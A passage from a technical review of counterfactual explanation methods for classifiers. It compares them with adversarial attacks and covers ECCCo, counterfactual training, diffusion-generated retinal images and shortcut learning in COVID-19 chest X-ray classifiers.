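Researchers disagree about whether this is the main reason adversarial examples exist, and Freiesleben reviews several explanations. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions that neither the training nor the test data cover. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linear behaviour of many models, as in the sum above. Tanay and Griffin placed them slightly outside the data distribution, near a tilted decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that models use patterns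 that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use.

The classifier labels the altered nine a seven whichever account is right, but the accounts differ on what the image shows. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the faint changes may contain real evidence for "seven", and the image shows what the classifier learned from the data. On the other accounts, the image mostly shows how the classifier behaves where the data hardly constrained it.

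### When a search and an attack give the same answer

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compare the two kinds of method mathematically. DeepFool, an attack published in 2016, looks for the smallest change that flips the sign of a score. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, this change is

δ = −f(x)·w / |w|²

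To apply this to the loan example, we subtract 100 from the score so that acceptance starts at zero. The applicant at (60, 10) then scores −20. With w = (1, 2) and |w|² = 5, the attack adds (4, 8) to her application, which moves it to (64, 18). As λ approached zero, the counterfactual search ended at the same point. An attack by Carlini and Wagner also moves the input along w, by an amount controlled by a constant c, and reaches (64, 18) when c = 4.

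Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the match is also exact when λ is positive and equal to |w|²/(|w|² − 1). This does not follow from their formula for the search. In the loan example, λ would be 1.25 and the search would stop at a score of 96.

Neural networks are not linear, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally. They used rank correlation to measure whether two methods rank the changes to the features in the same order, with 1 meaning full agreement. For a neural network trained on the Adult census data, Wachter and colleagues' search averaged 0.92 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.93 with DeepFool. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, the figures were 0.93 and 0.97. These datasets have far fewer features than an image, so the agreement may not carry over to digits.

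Restricting the search to the data distribution does not turn an attack into an explanation. The counterfactual method C-CHVAE and an attack that produces "natural adversarial examples" both search a generative model's latent space for the nearest point that changes the classifier's output. If they use the same generative model and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. For the neural networks, the rank correlation between the two methods' results was 0.98 on the census data and 1.00 on COMPAS.

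Freiesleben accepts that one search can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. He requires that the model get an adversarial example wrong, and he also distinguishes the two by distance. A counterfactual must be the closest input to the original that has a different output, but an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance ε of the original.

Under these definitions, the altered nine is adversarial, and it is also a counterfactual if no closer image changes the label. The REVISE image isn't adversarial if people agree that it shows a seven, because the classifier is then correct. But it isn't strictly a counterfactual if we measure distance in pixels, because the altered nine is closer to the original. Schut's image is adversarial only if it has a clear true label other than seven.

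This doesn't settle which image best describes the classifier. An image's true label depends on how people read digits, and an image that the classifier misclassifies may still accurately show how it works.

### Sampling what the classifier has learned

We judge whether an image is faithful by comparing it with p_θ(x | seven), the distribution of sevens that the classifier has implicitly learned, rather than with real sevens. A digit classifier does not normally produce images, so this distribution needs explanation.

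For each image, the classifier computes ten numbers called logits, one per digit. Taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all ten gives the probabilities of the ten labels. Altmeyer and colleagues borrow an idea from energy-based modelling, which reads the same numbers in the other direction. It fixes the label "seven" and treats an image as more probable the higher its seven logit is:

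p_θ(x | seven) ∝ exp(logit₇(x))

The negative of the logit is called the energy, so probable images have low energy. To draw samples, one can use Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeats this step:

x_new = x + (ε²/2)·∇logit₇(x) + ε·r

The gradient ∇logit₇(x) is the direction in pixel space that raises the seven logit fastest, and r is random noise, drawn anew at each step, that keeps the image from settling on a single peak. After very many very small steps, the images follow p_θ.

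Altmeyer and colleagues take 500 steps and, following common practice, set the step size and the amount of noise separately, multiplying the gradient by 1 and the noise by 0.01. At that step size the formula requires noise of about 1.4, more than a hundred times what they use. With so little noise, the process is close to plain gradient ascent towards the highest logit within reach, and the samples probably show the classifier's most extreme sevens more than its typical ones.

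Altmeyer and colleagues measure the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ by its average distance from the generated samples, and its implausibility by its average distance from a selection of real training examples of the target class. They use straight-line distance for tables of numbers. For images, they use a measure of structural dissimilarity, which is closer to how people compare pictures than pixel-by-pixel differences are.

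Average distance is a crude measure of whether something belongs to a distribution. Suppose a feature takes only the values 0 and 10 in the real data, equally often. A counterfactual at 0 has an average distance of 5 from the real data, and so does one at 5, where no real example exists.

### The ECCCo search

ECCCo, the search method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, starts from the original image and goes downhill on a sum of four terms:

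classification loss + λ₁·(distance from the original) − λ₂·logit₇(x′) + λ₃·(size of the prediction set)

The first two terms also appear in the search for an accepted loan application. The third rewards a high seven logit, which should move the image towards a typical seven according to the classifier. This term uses the classifier directly, so the search needs no separate generative model or Langevin samples.

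The fourth term discourages ambiguous images, using a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose that the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.2 for 95% of a held-out set of digits. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An image halfway between a nine and a seven may have both labels in its set, and the penalty pushes it towards having only "seven". (The search uses a smoothed version of the set size, since it needs a gradient.)

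A variant called ECCCo+ restricts changes to the main directions in which the training data vary. The table lists unfaithfulness first and implausibility second, with lower values better for both. The housing data come from California, and each housing model combines five networks. The joint energy models learned to generate realistic examples as well as classify them.

| Method | Housing, ordinary networks | Housing, joint energy models | Digits, ordinary network |
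|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 | 0.247 / 0.344 |
| Schut | 4.00 / 1.15 | 1.59 / 1.10 | 0.247 / 0.303 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 0.248 / 0.301 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 0.243 / 0.420 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 0.246 / 0.306 |

With the joint energy models, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by 18% and implausibility by 30% compared with the search of Wachter and colleagues. With the ordinary housing networks, it reduced unfaithfulness by 9% but increased implausibility by 72%. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this as correct, because if a model has not learned what realistic examples look like, a faithful explanation of it should not look realistic.

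The REVISE row supports the suspicion that the realism of its counterfactuals comes from the autoencoder rather than the classifier. On the housing data, their implausibility is almost the same for both kinds of model, 0.58 and 0.59, although the models have learned very different things.

The digit results are much weaker. ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness over the search of Wachter and colleagues is less than 2%, and its images are the least plausible of all. The implausibility score also doesn't seem to match how the images look to people. Schut's method scores 0.303 and REVISE 0.301, yet in the example of the nine, Schut's result looked adversarial and REVISE's looked like a seven. Altmeyer and colleagues also found that ECCCo+ produced much better-looking digits than REVISE, which the scores don't reflect.

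### Do the logits define a distribution?

The argument for ECCCo depends on exp(logit₇(x)) representing something the classifier has learned about sevens. For an ordinary classifier this is doubtful, because adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second network could copy the first but add 50 to all ten logits whenever the top left pixel is white. The two networks would give identical probabilities for every image, but under p_θ, nearly all of the second network's sevens would have a white pixel in the top left corner. Ordinary training compares only the probabilities with the correct labels, so it favors neither network.

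There may be no distribution to sample from. In the loan example, the score keeps rising with income and savings, so its exponential grows without limit and the probabilities cannot add up to 1. The "typical" accepted applicant would have unlimited income and savings. Images avoid this problem because pixel values have a limited range, but features in a table often have no such limit. Altmeyer and colleagues report that the energy term sometimes makes ECCCo overshoot unless they regularise it properly, which may be a milder form of the same problem.

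The results for joint energy models are the most convincing in the table, because training these models also raises the logits of real examples relative to those of generated ones, which ties the logits to the data. For an ordinary network, a generated seven still shows what raises the seven logit, but not what the network has learned a typical seven looks like.

That ECCCo does well on the faithfulness score is also not very surprising, because its search rewards a high target logit and the samples that define the score come from increasing the same logit.

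### Changing the classifier

If a classifier's own counterfactuals look like noise, one could also try to improve the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Training* by running a counterfactual search during training and using the results to adjust the model.

When a search that starts from a nine succeeds in reaching a seven, training compares the finished counterfactual with a real seven. It adjusts the weights to raise the logit for seven on the real image and lower it on the counterfactual, so later searches are less likely to make the same unrealistic changes. Training also takes an unfinished counterfactual from early in the search, when no pixel has changed by more than ε, and trains the classifier to keep labelling it a nine. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real sevens, the comparison with real sevens changes the weights less.

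The method can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. When comparing a counterfactual with a real example during training, the method copies the counterfactual's age into the real example. The two then have the same age, so the model has to tell them apart by other features.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared this training with ordinary training on nine datasets, using a version of ECCCo without the conformal term to generate the counterfactuals. The table shows percentage reductions, so a negative number means the result got worse. The first column uses the average distance to real examples. The second uses a measure that compares the whole collection of counterfactuals with the real examples and is zero only if their distributions match. The "Cost" column uses the distance to a counterfactual that only just changes the label when protected features must stay fixed.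 "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Dataset | Implausibility, average distance | Implausibility, distributions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 26 | 51 | 16 |
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | 59 | 94 | 43 |
| Interlocking moons (synthetic) | 20 | 8 (n.s.) | 5 |
| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | −2 (n.s.) | −28 (n.s.) | 41 |
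| Adult census | 0 (n.s.) | 34 | 4 (n.s.) |
| California housing | 11 | 63 | 44 |
| Credit card default | 10 | 50 | −18 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 25 | 66 |
| MNIST digits | 6 | −70 (n.s.) | −35 |

The largest gains in plausibility are on synthetic data. On the real datasets, the average distance to real examples fell by about a tenth at most, although the measure that compares distributions improved by more on all four tabular datasets. That measure is useless for the digits, because its standard error of 218 points is three times the estimate. Altmeyer and colleagues show a few counterfactuals, generated from one image of a zero, that look recognisable after the new training.

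The larger changes needed for digits may be a sign that the method works. Very small adversarial edits can change which digit an ordinary network predicts, and blocking those edits forces the search to make larger ones. Tests with deliberate attacks support this, since the new models kept much more of their accuracy than the ordinary ones.

These percentages include only valid counterfactuals, and on some datasets the searches failed much more often after the new training. The share of searches that reached the target fell from 99% to 68% on the Adult data and from 100% to 72% on the credit card default data. If the failures were mostly difficult cases, leaving them out makes the remaining counterfactuals look better. Altmeyer and colleagues don't regard lower validity as a defect and point out that a longer search can raise it.

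Protecting age had mixed results too. On credit card default, the model's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. On Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, even though the distance between an input and its counterfactual fell by two thirds. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including a poor choice of baseline for measuring sensitivity.

When REVISE supplied the counterfactuals during training, the gains were usually smaller and more erratic, and plausibility was more likely to get worse. This fits the idea that REVISE's images contain less information about the classifier's weaknesses, because the autoencoder has already cleaned up the images.

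Counterfactual training changes the model, so the resulting explanations describe the changed model. The method could help a bank that is about to build a classifier. It could also help one that is willing to retrain, since using it for only the second half of training still brought improvements. An auditor who wants to know why an existing classifier rejected someone last year still needs a faithful explanation of that classifier.

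### What people draw

People may find an explanation useful for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Evidence on this is scarce. According to a survey cited in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), only 7% of papers on counterfactual methods tested competing methods on users.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* asked people to make counterfactual images themselves. The researchers trained classifiers on MNIST and on QuickDraw, a collection of doodles of everyday objects, and picked images that the classifiers got wrong. A participant might see a five, learn that the program had called it a three, and then edit it with a simple drawing tool to help the program label it correctly. Forty-two people edited digits, and five took part in a pilot with doodles. One group in the digit study was told to make the smallest possible changes. The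 researchers compared people's edits with the results of four counterfactual methods on the same images, including REVISE and the search of Wachter and colleagues.

People made meaningful edits, larger than the minimum, that brought the image closer to a typical member of the target class. This is evidence against the assumption that people want the smallest change, at least for images, and it suggests that an almost invisible change to a nine would be of little use to them as an explanation.

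The task differs from turning a nine into a seven, though. The misread digit was already a five, so the obvious edit was to make it look more like a typical five. A drawing tool also makes it easy to add a stroke but very hard to change hundreds of pixels by a few per cent each.

The participants knew which label the classifier had given but nothing about how it worked, so their edits came from their own idea of a five. If REVISE produces similar edits, it has matched what people expect, but the classifier may still rely on faint pixel patterns that no participant would think of drawing.

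Earlier studies of images give little reason to assume that people learn from the counterfactuals they like. Goyal and colleagues highlighted the parts of bird photographs that separated one species from another. Their 26 participants reached 77.8% accuracy with these explanations, 74.3% with highlights that made no comparison and 71.1% with no explanation, but the differences were not significant at the usual level. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw objects for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, examples from the intended class improved people's understanding of the system, but similar-looking examples from other classes did not.

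People can also trust an explanation more than they should. In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, people with a simulated app for insulin advice followed its recommendations even when they were wrong, and counterfactual explanations did not help them predict the right answer. A convincing seven could have a similar effect on someone checking a digit classifier. The almost unchanged nine is harder to learn from, but it would at least show the postal service that its machine can misread a digit any postal worker would read correctly.

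## Retinal images: generating a diseased version of a healthy eye

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors check photographs of the retina for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, which appears as tiny red dots, patches of bleeding and pale deposits. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph healthy and a doctor asks what a diseased version of the same eye would look like. A search that changes pixels freely may produce an image that looks unchanged but gets a different label, as with the handwritten nine.

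Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, generated counterfactuals with visible signs of disease. They used 92,745 photographs of 27,926 people from a screening programme, graded as healthy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage. Their main classifier separates healthy and mild cases from the rest. It labels 92.4% of photographs correctly, but 89.5% of the test photographs are healthy or mild, so labelling every photograph healthy or mild would be nearly as accurate. The classifier's accuracy averaged over the two categories is 80.7%.

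### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Training begins with a process that needs no learning. Over T small steps (1,000 in the retinal study), a program shrinks the image's pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise, until nothing but noise remains. One can jump straight to step t with a single formula:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

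Here x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise from a standard bell curve, and a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. If a_t is 0.25, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 = −0.47.

A neural network then receives the noisy image and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Many combinations of image and noise add up to the same x_t, so the network has to learn which images are likely in order to estimate the noise well. After training on many retinal images, it can treat a branching dark line as a blood vessel and isolated speckles as noise.

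Given an estimate of the noise, we can solve the formula for x₀ to estimate the clean image, written x̂₀. If the network estimates the noise in the pixel above as −0.9 instead of −1, the recovered value is 0.63 instead of 0.8. Such errors are large when most of the image is noise, so the model removes the noise in steps. At each step, it computes a slightly less noisy average image μ and adds a little fresh noise with variance Σ. Starting from pure noise, this process produces a new image that resembles the training data.

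Ilanchezian and colleagues trained the diffusion model without diagnostic labels. They added 2,631 photographs from two other collections, mostly of diseased eyes, and repeated diseased examples so that healthy eyes would not dominate. The diffusion model therefore learned a different distribution from that of the classifier's training data, in which 82% of eyes were healthy. This made lesions easier to generate, but it also means that an image can be realistic according to the diffusion model and still be rare in the screening programme.

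### Steering each step towards a diagnosis

An unguided diffusion model might generate any retina, healthy or not. Classifier guidance shifts the mean image at each step in the direction that makes the wanted diagnosis more probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next image x given the wanted diagnosis y is proportional to the product of the diffusion model's bell curve, which has mean μ and variance Σ, and the classifier's probability p(y | x). If the logarithm of p(y | x) changes roughly linearly near μ, with gradient g, the product is approximately a bell curve with the same variance Σ and mean μ + Σg.

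A classifier trained on clean photographs may give meaningless gradients on noisy ones, so the method applies it to the estimated clean image x̂₀. A second gradient keeps the result close to the patient's own photograph. An earlier version of the study, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, gives the full update:

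μ_new = μ + Σ · |μ| · (λ_c · g_c/|g_c| − λ_d · g_d/|g_d|)

The vector g_c is the gradient of log p(y | x̂₀), and g_d is the gradient of the distance between x̂₀ and the original photograph. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so λ_c and λ_d set how strongly each one affects the image. Without this scaling, one would have to tune the weights for each image, a problem that Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) found in an earlier method. The scaling comes from their paper, *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, as does the choice to add noise to the photograph only up to step T/2 before removing it. Stopping at T/2 preserves the coarse layout of the eye.

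The distance weight λ_d makes a visible difference. Ilanchezian and colleagues measured how often a counterfactual failed to get the wanted label:

| Direction of the change | Failed at λ_d = 0.3 | Failed at λ_d = 0.5 | Failed at λ_d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy to diseased | 0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Diseased to healthy | 6.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% |

At a setting of 0.2, lesions disappeared almost completely, but the blood vessels also changed, so the image no longer showed the same eye. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5, partly by visual judgement. The size and number of lesions in a counterfactual therefore depend on this setting as well as on the classifier. Generating one image took a little over a minute.

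### Which classifier do the images explain?

The ordinary classifier's gradients alone added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy eyes. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second, adversarially robust classifier. During training, they searched for the small changes to each photograph that most shifted the predicted probabilities, and penalised the classifier for the shift. The gradients of such classifiers tend to follow visible features, and here they produced clear red dots and bleeding. But the robust classifier was less accurate, averaging 74.4% over the two categories.

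The images in the expert study used both classifiers, through a method from Augustin and colleagues called cone projection. Picture a cone around the ordinary classifier's gradient that contains every direction within 30° of it. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside the cone, the method uses it as it is. Otherwise the method uses a direction on the edge of the cone:

0.87 · p + 0.5 · r

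Here p is the direction of the ordinary gradient, and r is the direction of what remains of the robust gradient after subtracting its part along p. The numbers are the cosine and sine of 30°. If the two gradients are less than 120° apart, a small step in this direction raises the ordinary classifier's probability for the wanted diagnosis.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the ordinary classifier may have little influence on what the image looks like, even though it nominally has more than the robust one. They measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 everyday photographs, and 97.7% of the pairs were more than 60° apart. Unrelated gradients would give roughly the same result, because two random directions in a space with nearly 200,000 dimensions are almost always close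 to perpendicular. In their examples, using only the robust classifier made little visible difference, probably because the ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise, which the diffusion model removes.

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), Väth, Frühwald and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The random network never assigned the images to the target class, but five working classifiers did so for between 14% and 23% of them. When Väth and colleagues removed the cone projection, these figures fell to between 0% and 4%, so most of the recognisable changes had come from the robust classifier.

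Both experiments used everyday photographs, and two retinal classifiers trained on the same eyes may agree more. Even so, the retinal counterfactuals don't reflect the ordinary classifier alone. The changes they show count as evidence of disease for that classifier, but the robust classifier and the diffusion model also influenced what those changes look like.

In the opposite direction, from diseased to healthy, Ilanchezian and colleagues found that lesions disappeared even under the ordinary classifier's weak guidance. Adding noise can hide a small red dot, and the diffusion model may then fill the area with normal retina regardless of the classifier's gradient. A control edit could test this by adding and removing the same noise with λ_c set to zero. If a lesion also disappears in the control, its disappearance is not evidence about the classifier.

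### The expert study

Ilanchezian and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to spot the generated images. Each question showed two real photographs and one counterfactual, all healthy or all diseased, for at most 20 seconds, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the 80 questions used diffusion counterfactuals, and the other half used images from an older method that uses gradients to change pixels directly, without a generative model.

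The participants picked out 36.3% of the diffusion counterfactuals, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.7% to 41.1%. This includes the 33.3% expected from guessing. If they recognised some images and guessed on the rest, the upper end of the interval would mean that they recognised about 12%. The older method's images were easy to spot, at 90.4% for the ophthalmologists and 80.6% for the AI researchers, often because they had artificial lines or waves around the lesions. This comparison shows that the participants could detect poor images in the time allowed. (Two of the AI researchers were authors of the paper.)

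The test included only successful counterfactuals. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose images at random from those whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly and whose new versions it assigned to the target class with a confidence above 0.5. The result therefore does not describe everything the method produces.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals showed disease that needed referral. They were right for 81% of the real photographs and agreed with the intended diagnosis for 78% of the counterfactuals. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the counterfactuals was wide, from about 64% to 88%. The counterfactuals were also a favourable selection, because more than five participants in the first test had taken each of them for real.

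The results were worse for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show a cross-section of the retina, including its layers and any fluid between them. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained new models on scans that were normal or showed one of three conditions: abnormal vessel growth, deposits under the retina, or swelling due to diabetes. The ophthalmologists identified the generated scans more often than chance in all four categories. They did best with generated normal scans, at 66.7%. In these, the model had often replaced fluid-filled cavities with normal-looking tissue but left the retina at the wrong thickness.

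Realism tests like these evaluate the image generator. As with the seven that REVISE produced, the generator can draw convincing lesions whether or not the classifier uses them. The second test shows that ophthalmologists recognise the changes as signs of disease, so the images may be useful for teaching, but a classifier could label the same images as diseased for other reasons.

We learn more about the classifier from the unrealistic scans than from the realistic ones. It labelled them normal with high confidence although the retina had the wrong thickness, so normal thickness was not necessary for that label. A better generator would have corrected the thickness, and we would not have seen this. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture, since most of the diseased scans in its training data were extreme cases.

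Keeping images realistic can also hide features that the classifier uses. When all five grades of retinopathy were targets, the method rarely produced convincing severe or proliferative cases, and the classifier gave them a probability below 0.25. Only 480 of the 46,921 training photographs from the screening programme belonged to these grades. Some real photographs of advanced disease show scars from laser treatment, which a classifier could easily use as a shortcut. The counterfactuals mostly lacked these scars, but the diffusion model may have been trained on too few examples to reproduce them, so their absence doesn't show that the classifier ignores them.

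### Other ways to keep an image realistic

**Gradient ascent in latent coordinates.** When a latent-space search such as REVISE takes a small step in the coordinates z to raise the classifier's score f, the image changes by an amount proportional to

J · Jᵀ · ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels and the matrix J records how the image changes with each coordinate. If the decoder cannot change the image in some direction, J removes that direction from the gradient.

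Some decoders are invertible, so every possible image has coordinates, including unrealistic ones. The search then stays near realistic images only because the decoder stretches realistic directions much more than others. For example, suppose a decoder for the loan models with two equal features turns (z₁, z₂) into x₁ = z₁ + 0.1·z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − 0.1·z₂. The gradient of the model that uses only x₁ is (1, 0), but a gradient step in z changes the features in the direction (1.01, 0.99). For the model that uses only x₂, the gradient is (0, 1) and the direction is (0.99, 1.01). Both searches move almost exactly along the line where the features are equal, so the explanations barely show the difference between the models.

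With images, the decoder may not filter out enough of the adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues ran a gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder that reproduces images very closely, they got only invisible, adversarial changes. Running a diffusion model in the same latent space gave more meaningful ones. They also replaced the robust classifier with a filter. Their diffusion model accepts a class label, so the difference between its noise estimates with and without the label gives a direction towards the class. The filter divides the latent image into patches and keeps the classifier's gradient only in patches where it roughly agrees with this direction. This removes the robust classifier's influence, but the filter could also remove a shortcut that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

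**Changing named concepts.** In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) add a layer to the diffusion model to estimate attributes such as "smiling" or "young". To generate a counterfactual, a user switches an attribute on or off, and the model removes noise accordingly. The gradient of a separate classifier determines where the image may change, and the method pulls everything else back towards the original.

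Oueslati and colleagues compared the concept method with a latent-space version of Augustin and colleagues' method. When both added smiles to photographs of celebrities, the concept method's average pixel change was 31% smaller. It produced the wanted label in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the other method. A face detector failed on 2.4% of the concept method's images and 3.8% of the other's.

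When the task was to add beards to women, however, the older method got the label "beard" for 75% of the images and the concept method for only 1%, since bearded women are very rare in the training data. Oueslati and colleagues count the low rate as a strength, because the model avoids implausible faces. But it is a drawback for someone studying the classifier, because the concept method mostly returns a face without a beard, which doesn't show whether the classifier can detect a beard on a woman's face. The older method's images show that it can, even if the beards look pasted on.

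**Flow matching.** Diffusion models pass through noise, but flow matching can move an image directly from one class to another. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, train a network to predict a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction each pixel should change. The training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, and draw images that the classifier assigns to each.
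2. Pair each source image x₀ with the most similar target image x₁ in the batch, judged by an autoencoder's latent coordinates.
3. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1 and blend the pair into x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁.
4. Train the network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t, t and the two classes.

If a pixel is 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target, its value halfway is 0.5 and its velocity is 0.6 throughout. When many pairs produce similar blends, the network learns an average velocity. A second training term moves x_t a short way along the predicted velocity and penalises the network if the classifier does not give the resulting image the target label. The weight of this term increases as t approaches 1. To generate a counterfactual, one starts with the original image and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

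Sevellec and colleagues report that CounterFlow matched or improved on earlier methods in realism and in reaching the target class, with much less computation. In some of their examples, handwritten digits change into other digits but keep their slant and stroke thickness. The classifier affects the result only during training, when it sorts the images and contributes to the second term. Two accurate classifiers would sort most images identically, so only the second term could make their counterfactuals differ much. Explaining a new classifier would also require training a new network.

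### Image quality as a goal

Researchers commonly judge these methods by how realistic their images look and how little they change. Väth and colleagues argue for a broader evaluation on large sets of images, including failures, since many papers rely on selected examples and small user studies. They propose four measures:

- how often the classifier being explained gives the target label
- how often other classifiers give it
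- how different the counterfactual looks from the original, using a measure based on a neural network's responses
- how closely the generated images as a group match real ones, using a standard score called FID

The second measure is meant to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which other classifiers should be less likely to accept. Väth and colleagues tested the measures on 92,400 images, which they generated for seven classifiers using Augustin and colleagues' method and variants of it. The table shows results for four of these classifiers, with cone projection switched on and target classes closely related to the original ones, such as leopard for an image of a cheetah. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

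| Classifier being explained | Gives the target label | Other classifiers give it | Visual difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| ConvNeXt (2022) | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

The random network has better explanations than the robust one if we judge only by the last two columns. Its counterfactuals change the images least and have about the same FID as AlexNet's, even though a random network has nothing to explain. The robust network scores worst on both measures, although its images are most often recognised as the target by other classifiers. Väth and colleagues compute FID between the counterfactuals and the images they started from, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

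Väth and colleagues consider low agreement among classifiers informative rather than a fault in the method. If ConvNeXt gives the target label and the others don't, ConvNeXt may be relying on features that aren't essential to the class, and its users should know that. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the other classifiers learned from the same photographs and could have learned to rely on the same inessential features.

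A classifier with a known shortcut would allow a more direct test. One could add a small camera mark to every diseased eye in the training photographs, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and then generate a diseased version of a healthy eye. A faithful counterfactual would contain the mark, even if an ophthalmologist preferred one with convincing lesions. The diffusion model would also need to be trained on images with the mark, or it might remove the feature the classifier uses.

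## Chest X-rays: generated counterfactuals and manual edits

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that these networks relied on shortcuts. They trained similar classifiers and examined them with generated counterfactuals and manual edits. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version the following year (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021).

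### Recognising the disease or the source

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce at the time, so researchers combined a small collection of positive images with a large, older collection of negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues copied this practice in their Dataset I. Its positive images are 408 radiographs of 262 patients, which the GitHub-COVID project gathered from scientific papers and websites. Its negative images are 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 patients at a single US hospital.

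Anything that identifies the source of an image in Dataset I also predicts its label. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. As with the two loan features that are equal for every applicant, testing on more images from the same two sources cannot distinguish a classifier that recognises the disease from one that recognises the source.

In Dataset II, the 96,270 negative radiographs come from one hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several, and the two collections cover different periods. The dataset was supposed to have fewer such differences, because the same research team published both collections and all the images come from the Valencia region of Spain.

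A classifier that labelled every image negative would be right 99.6% of the time on Dataset I and 98.4% on Dataset II, so accuracy is a poor measure here. DeGrave and colleagues used the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The classifiers trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on Dataset II. (If we count from the 0.5 that guessing gives, a fall from 1 to 0.75 would be a loss of half.) Classifiers trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, so drawing all the images from one region did not solve the problem.

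Such a drop could have other causes. Very flexible networks may be more prone to learning shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same problem. The two datasets also define a positive case differently. The images from scientific papers probably show visible signs of disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and possibly normal lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

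The performance that remains at a new hospital isn't necessarily due to the disease either. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, and these networks also worked on the other dataset. If COVID-19 patients in both places are more often men, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance comes from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but the networks' ability to recognise sex doesn't prove that the COVID-19 classifiers used it.

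These classifiers probably posed little risk to patients. In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave calls their clinical use "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

### Generators trained on the two classes

To find out what distinguishes positive from negative images, DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The version they used, CycleGAN, has two generators. G turns a negative radiograph x into a positive one, and F turns a positive radiograph y into a negative one. Each generator has its own discriminator. For G and its discriminator D, training uses the average of

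log D(y) + log(1 − D(G(x)))

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this sum and the generator's weights to lower it. Suppose D gives a real positive image a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If G improves until D gives its image 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.02. D then has to learn another difference between real and generated images, which G in turn learns to remove.

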